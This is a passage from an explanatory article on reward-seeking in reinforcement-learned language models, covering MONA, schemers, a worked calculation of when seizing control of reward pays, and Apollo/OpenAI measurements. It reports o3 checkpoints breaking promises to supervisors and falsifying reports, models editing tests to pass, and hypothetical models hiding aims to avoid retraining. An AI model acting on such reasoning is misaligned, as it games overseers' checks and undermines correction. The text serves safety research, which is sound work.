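A language model may also be able to plan before this training begins. Models trained only to predict the next token can write coherent paragraphs because they imitate text by people who planned ahead. A single step under MONA can be a whole response, which leaves room for a lot of reasoning about later steps. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could reason about its own goals and choose an action that commits it to pursuing them in later steps. MONA wouldn't reinforce that action for its later benefits,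 but it wouldn't discourage the action either if it looked good to the overseer. The model might even seek approval for its current action, which is a short-sighted form of reward-seeking.

An agent can also carry out a long exploit by chance, if every step happens to look good. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less likely than finding one by optimising for it, but they could not prove that shorter horizons are always safer or always less effective. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead gets the best possible return, 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91. The theorem about incentives therefore describes what MONA training rewards, and developers would still have to test what a trained model does.

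## Reward-seeking: when the agent aims at the reward itself

OpenAI's boat circled because circling had scored well during training, and that explanation works whether or not the agent had any concept of a score. Language models are a harder case because the text they learn from before reinforcement learning describes training, test suites and graders, the usually automated processes that score a model's answers. A capable model could therefore work out what its own grader rewards and aim at that. Reward-seeking means letting beliefs about the grader guide behaviour. Reward hacking doesn't require such beliefs, since a model can exploit a faulty test out of habit without any idea that a grader exists.

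### Turner's argument

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents usually do not aim at reward. In Turner's example, a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, training strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns that a button delivers the reward, that knowledge gives it no reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened a computation like "do whatever produces reward". A robot that cared about tidying might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train it to press buttons instead of tidying.

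Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that it need not produce agents that seek reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people mostly pursue other things. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always comes with it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a red goal, training favours the aim of reaching red things as strongly as the aim of getting reward.

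Theorems also guarantee that some algorithms find the policy with the highest reward, but only if the agent tries everything, which no real agent does. A robot that never presses the button doesn't learn to seek it, just as a person who never tries cocaine doesn't learn to want it.

Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods and originally assumed that an untrained agent would have no computations about reward to strengthen. But a language model may reason about its grader from the start of reinforcement learning, because pretraining has already taught it what graders are. Turner acknowledged this gap in 2025, and now accepts that training may well strengthen such reasoning and regards the question as empirical.

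### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, start from much the same mechanism but are more worried. In their behavioural selection model, any computation that influences an AI's actions gains influence if those actions cause training to strengthen it. They predict what an AI will aim at by asking which aims would lead to behaviour that training reinforces.

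Suppose a coding model gets reward for passing tests, and a few of the tests are wrong. A model that aims to write correct programs loses reward on those tests. Three other kinds of model don't:

- A reward-seeker works out what the tests check and satisfies them.
- A schemer wants something else, such as long-term power, and satisfies the tests so that training leaves its aim alone.
- A model with a patchwork of habits has one for writing good code and another for matching a test even when it looks wrong.

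The patchwork of habits is close to what Turner expects, and Mallen and Shlegeris don't rule it out. Habits are quick and reliable, and a few may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of grader. But a patchwork does badly in a new environment where the model has no habit, while a reward-seeker can reason about what the new grader is likely to check.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives another reason to expect reward-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer needs extra reasoning about when to stop pursuing reward, and this reasoning may weaken because training never uses it. None of this shows that reward-seeking is likely. Current models keep a lot of their pretrained behaviour, and many finish training without trying exploits that would have earned high reward.

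Both sides agree that training can only strengthen reasoning that occurs, but they disagree about how often a model reasons about its grader early in training and how much that reasoning helps.

### A toy scaling law

*Physics of RL* turns those two quantities into a small mathematical model. Suppose a model's attempts at a task are either reward-seeking or not. Its expected reward is

p·s + (1 − p)·l

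where p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, s is the average reward of such attempts and l is the average reward of the others. Training can raise p, but it can also raise s and l by making the model better at each approach.

Suppose a model seeks reward with probability p = 0.001, succeeding with probability s = 0.6 when it does and l = 0.4 when it doesn't. If training adjusts the log-odds of each quantity by gradient ascent on expected reward, the initial gradient for p is p(1 − p)(s − l), or about 0.0002. The gradient for l is (1 − p)·l(1 − l), or about 0.24, which is 1,200 times as large. The model therefore gets better at the task without reward-seeking, and reward-seeking loses its advantage before it becomes common.

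Adding environments changes this. If a tendency to seek reward carries over fully from one environment to another, but skill at one task is useless for the next, only the pushes on p add up across environments. With 1,200 environments, the total push on p starts out equal to the push on l. If p were ten times smaller, it would take 12,000 environments. Plotting the number of environments needed against p on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. In simulations of the full model, *Physics of RL* found a nearly straight boundary between the runs where reward-seeking won and those where it didn't.

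More varied training may make reward-seeking more likely, even when it starts out very rare. This hypothesis depends heavily on the assumption that reward-seeking transfers better than ordinary skill. One reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with graders. Nobody has yet measured these quantities in a real training run. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* presents another simple model, in which the solution that training reaches can depend on which strategies the agent happens to try first.

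The scaling law doesn't include reward timing. Timing could matter indirectly, for example if a late reward slowed the learning of ordinary skills more than the learning of guesses about the grader, but that is speculation.

### One action, one episode, or longer

Timing matters more directly to what a reward-seeker would be seeking. "Reward" could cover three different spans:

| Scope of the aim | What the agent tries to increase |
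|---|---|
| Return on the action | The rewards that training credits to the current action |
| Reward on the episode | The reward shared by all actions in the current episode |
| Reward beyond the episode | Reward in other episodes too, perhaps for every copy of the model |

Language models are usually trained with γ = 1 and a single reward at the end, so every action in an episode has the same return. An agent that cares only about the current action's return then makes the same choices as one that cares about the whole episode's reward, and training gives no reason to expect one aim over the other. With γ below 1, only the first agent would have a reason to hurry, provided the second wanted the undiscounted total.

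Suppose three actions are followed by rewards of 2, 3 and 5. With γ = 1, their returns are 10, 8 and 5. Both aims still lead to the same choices, because the second action can't change the 2 that came before it. Anything that raises the return of 8 raises the total of 10 by the same amount. Redwood Research notes that ordinary discounting doesn't create a conflict between actions either, since the agent at each step is content to let its later self choose the next action.

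So several rewards are not enough to make the aims lead to different behavior. Behavior does differ if a late action can rewrite an earlier score. For example, changing the 2 to a 12 would raise the episode's total by 10 but add nothing to the return of the action that changed it. Behavior also differs if training judges different actions by different standards, as MONA does.

In the task where a model writes its own tests and then a program, suppose good tests earn an approval of 1 and lead to a program reward of 4, while trivial tests earn an approval of 0 and lead to a program reward of 10. An agent that wants the highest total reward writes trivial tests, because they earn 10 in total and good tests earn 5. But MONA credits the test-writing step only with its approval, so an agent that wants the highest return for that step writes good tests. Training with MONA therefore makes an agent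 more likely to write good tests and less likely to write trivial ones.

Redwood Research therefore suggests MONA as a way to produce action-level aims deliberately, though it might just as well produce a mix of habits. Such aims could also arise by accident. For example, PPO limits how much each update can change the probability of an action, so the incentives for different actions in an episode may differ slightly.

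### Why a longer episode is more dangerous

A reward-seeking agent might get more reward by taking control of the process that assigns it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much of the episode the agent expects to be left.

Suppose an agent earns an average reward of 0.9 per task by working honestly. Seizing control would take as long as 20 tasks, during which the agent would earn nothing, and would then bring a reward of 1 per task. In an episode of T tasks, honest work brings a total reward of 0.9T and seizing control brings T − 20, so seizing control brings more only if the episode is longer than 200 tasks. If the attempt has a 5% chance of failing and leaving the agent with nothing, the threshold rises to 380 tasks.

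An agent whose reward arrives after one short task has no time to carry out a long-term plan for getting it, but one that regards its whole working life at a company as a single episode might have time. This depends on where the agent believes the episode ends, and the boundaries can be hard to see. Redwood Research defines an episode by which actions share a reward, so several conversations might belong to one episode if they contribute to one score. If developers reward a model separately for admitting to its mistakes, the admission belongs to a different episode from the mistakes.

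An action-level agent looks safer still, because a single action is unlikely to be enough to take control. Many actions would have to work together, but once the agent controlled the reward, it could withhold it from the earlier actions that helped. Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker, after a case in which a stranded traveller promises to pay a driver for a lift into town but has no selfish reason to pay after arriving. Redwood Research puts little trust in this protection, because an agent that controls the reward gives up almost nothing by sharing it. Even a slight inclination to reward earlier help could therefore be enough to sustain cooperation.

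It is also unclear what a reward-seeker would do after release, when there may be no reward to seek. It might behave as if it were still in training, since its actions could earn reward only if it were. Or its other motives might start to determine its behavior as it became more confident that nobody was scoring it.

### Aims that reach beyond the episode

Training credits an action only with reward from its own episode, which seems to favour agents that seek reward only within that episode. But a language model has already learned from text that treats an AI as a single character with a name, and developers often train it to have a stable identity across conversations. If the model comes to want reward for "itself", that could mean reward for all its copies, including those in other episodes.

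Reinforcement learning corrects a model's concern for reward in future episodes only where episodes affect one another. For example, a model that gets a separate reward for admitting mistakes may hide an exploit if it cares about future episodes, so that developers don't fix it. Hiding the exploit lowers its score for honesty, while a model that cares only about the current episode confesses and collects the reward. Where episodes are isolated, the two models may behave identically, so training doesn't select against the one that cares about future episodes.

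A model that seeks reward beyond the current episode might also learn to hide that aim. It would give up some reward now to keep training from changing what it wants. Such a model is close to a schemer, and it is harder to catch than one that cares only about the current episode. In an "honest test", developers truthfully offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that cares only about the episode should accept, assuming it believes them. A model with the longer aim has a reason to refuse, because accepting might lead the developers to retrain it.

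One researcher has tentatively estimated how likely these possibilities are for near-future models. Among reward-seekers, the estimates are 55% for aims that don't extend beyond the episode, 20% for longer aims that the model doesn't protect, and 25% for longer aims that it does. The researcher favours the first mainly because near-future models probably won't be very good at protecting their aims and their sense of self seems easy to change. These are judgements, and no experiment supports the exact figures, but 45% is a high probability for the two more dangerous kinds combined.

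### Measuring reward-seeking by changing beliefs

A model that seeks its grader's approval and a model that aims to do what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed accordingly. The method resembles the test in which researchers move a rat's water.

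The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, began with matters of taste in programming, such as whether to build a list with an ordinary loop or with a "comprehension", Python's compact alternative. They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and papers about a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers loops. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

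(share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when leadership prefers them)

A gap of +100 percentage points means the model always follows the grader, and −100 means it always follows leadership. The documents never showed an AI acting on the preferences, so the model had no example to copy.

Højmark and colleagues found that they had to set two parties' preferences against each other. In early trials, they taught a model about one party at a time. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured comprehensions and reasoned that leadership would want to obey the law. Similarly, a model that began using comprehensions after learning that the grader liked them could have assumed that users liked them too.

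The researchers tested the method on three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the user or the leadership. The method mostly identified the party each version was trained to please, but the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. That may be because the original model already favoured the grader and the training hadn't fully overcome this.

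### What happened to o3

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run trained for capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones did. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed much less. The increase therefore probably wasn't just because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better.

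Another test measured honesty instead of coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

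The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so they didn't cause the 87% rate. It became honest only when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the task done. A second test, which tempted models to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

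Training a model to cheat had a large effect too. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 with rewards for passing tests, and both had learned to edit the tests. After this training, the average shift towards the grader on short Python tasks rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the models' particular tricks, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than a habit of editing test files.

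This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce an aim that the agent represents, not just behaviour that was rewarded. Abel and Ho define a goal as something that combines with new knowledge to redirect what an agent does, which is roughly what happened here. The evidence also counts against the strongest reading of Turner's argument, at least for models that already know what a grader is.

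There are good reasons for caution, though, most of which Højmark and colleagues raise themselves:

- The upward trend comes from a single training run, and it was clear in only two of the four main sets of coding tasks.
- The tasks were mostly short, so the results may not apply to long projects.
- Training on fake documents may have changed the models in other ways.
- If the method finds nothing in a new model, the model may not be reward-seeking, or it may not have absorbed the documents.
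- The checkpoints were not the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training.

More capable models might also notice that somebody had planted the beliefs.

Evidence from the internals of other models is weaker. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings that Claude Fable 5 tracks whether a training environment is easy to exploit, and that suppressing its internal representation of the grader lowers its reward. But a reader of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a summary of the study, quotes a caveat from Anthropic's report that suppressing the representation mostly changed style and presentation and did not dramatically increase bad behaviour.

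### Which kind of reward-seeker?

None of these tests shows what span of time the model's aim covers. Højmark and colleagues also use a definition that includes both a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it as a means to something else.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* shows how hard it is to tell whether an agent is aiming at the reward itself. In the experiment, o3 checkpoints received a direct instruction and a hint that disobeying it by writing an odd number would earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released o3. It did so even when the hint was in a programming language that is very hard to read, and sometimes even after a warning that people would review its reasoning. It did not follow the hint when the label said "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward".

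One reader thought this suggested an aim limited to the episode, since a schemer would be unlikely to reveal itself for such a small reward. A researcher who had studied the model disagreed. The model's written reasoning often concluded that the warning was a bluff, so it may not have thought it was revealing anything. It had also had no safety training, which left it little reason to avoid being caught. The researcher added that the reasoning was so long and convoluted that it would support almost any interpretation. That seems right, so the o3 results can't yet settle the dispute over longer aims.

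### Does reward timing change any of this?

No published experiment seems to have varied the timing of reward and measured reward-seeking. Studies such as *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compare rewards for each step with rewards for the final answer, but only as ways to improve mathematical reasoning. The cheating versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 got reward only for accepted solutions, and nobody trained matching versions with reward for each step.

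In the closest experiments, by Krueger and colleagues, selection among agents trained with γ = 0 led them to act in ways that increased later reward. One of the tests shows why this isn't evidence of reward-seeking. A program had to predict two random numbers at each step, and the best guess for both was 0. But guessing more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict on the next step. Programs didn't learn to exploit this under ordinary training, but many did when Krueger and colleagues repeatedly copied the best programs over the worst. Each program consisted of just two adjustable numbers, so it can't have represented reward.

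A direct test of the effect of timing looks feasible. Researchers could train three copies of one model, one with a single final reward, one with rewards at each step and one with MONA, then apply the contrastive method to each. It would be hard to keep the grading equally good for all three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that step rewards are easier to exploit when designers specify them badly, so a difference between the copies might come from worse grading rather than timing.

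### Giving reward-seekers what they want

If a model wants reward, developers could provide it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes this for unintended wants that take few resources to satisfy. In the same way, societies try to make sure people can get food, because most would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. Giving a model a high score takes almost no resources. A developer could even give it an actual training update if it wanted one, as long as it didn't mind the developer discarding the updated copy.

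To find the right reward, the developer offers the model a choice on a sample of real tasks between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99% chance of whichever easily provided thing the model wants most. The developer adjusts the guaranteed reward until the model is roughly indifferent between the two. From then on, the model gets that reward for every task unless the developer catches it undermining human control. A small bonus for good work can preserve some incentive to try.

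The earlier example shows how this could help. With honest work worth 0.9 per task, seizing control yielded more reward in any episode longer than 200 tasks. If the developer guarantees 0.99 per task, the threshold rises to 2,000 tasks. If the attempt also has a 5% chance of failure, seizing control never yields more. As with homeostatic reward, the agent has little to gain when its need is nearly satisfied.

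The proposal might also improve the model's work. A model that is mostly helpful but also seeks high scores may produce subtly wrong research that looks good to a grader. If its score were guaranteed, it could focus on being helpful, which would matter most for work that people can't easily check.

The author raises serious objections to the idea. A model may have other, more ambitious aims. If 90% of its motivation is for reward and 10% is for power, satisfying the motivation for reward leaves the motivation for power to guide its behavior, although the model would still have a reason to avoid losing its payment. A model might also overestimate its chances of seizing control, or doubt that the payments are real. It has some reason to doubt them, since the contrastive method shows that developers can plant false beliefs.

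A satisfied model may also become lazy. Perhaps the prospect of reward kept it working after its code failed for the tenth time. More training could restore its effort, but might also make it harder to satisfy, much as people get used to a higher salary. Some people who read drafts of the proposal saw no problem here, while others saw an almost certain failure. Metoyer's experiments are weak evidence of this risk, because agents that could satisfy their needs by pressing a button mostly failed to learn their task. However, those agents were learning from scratch, while a trained language model already has the skills it needs.

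Finding out a model's preferences is another obstacle. When the author tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, it generally denied having any such preferences. The denial may be true, or the model may have judged that admitting to them would look bad.

How well the procedure works also depends on the time scope of the model's aim. It assumes that developers can satisfy a want separately on each task, which suits a model that seeks reward on the episode but poorly suits one with a longer-term aim. If a model wants its weights kept forever, developers can't vary what they offer across repeated trials, because in the end they either keep the weights or they don't. Reward won't satisfy a model that seeks it only as a route to power.

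Satisfying a model could also hide useful evidence, because reward-seekers that misbehave give researchers natural examples to study and the public a reason to take the risk seriously. The author accepts this drawback, arguing that nobody should deliberately keep today's models more dangerous to get a clearer warning.
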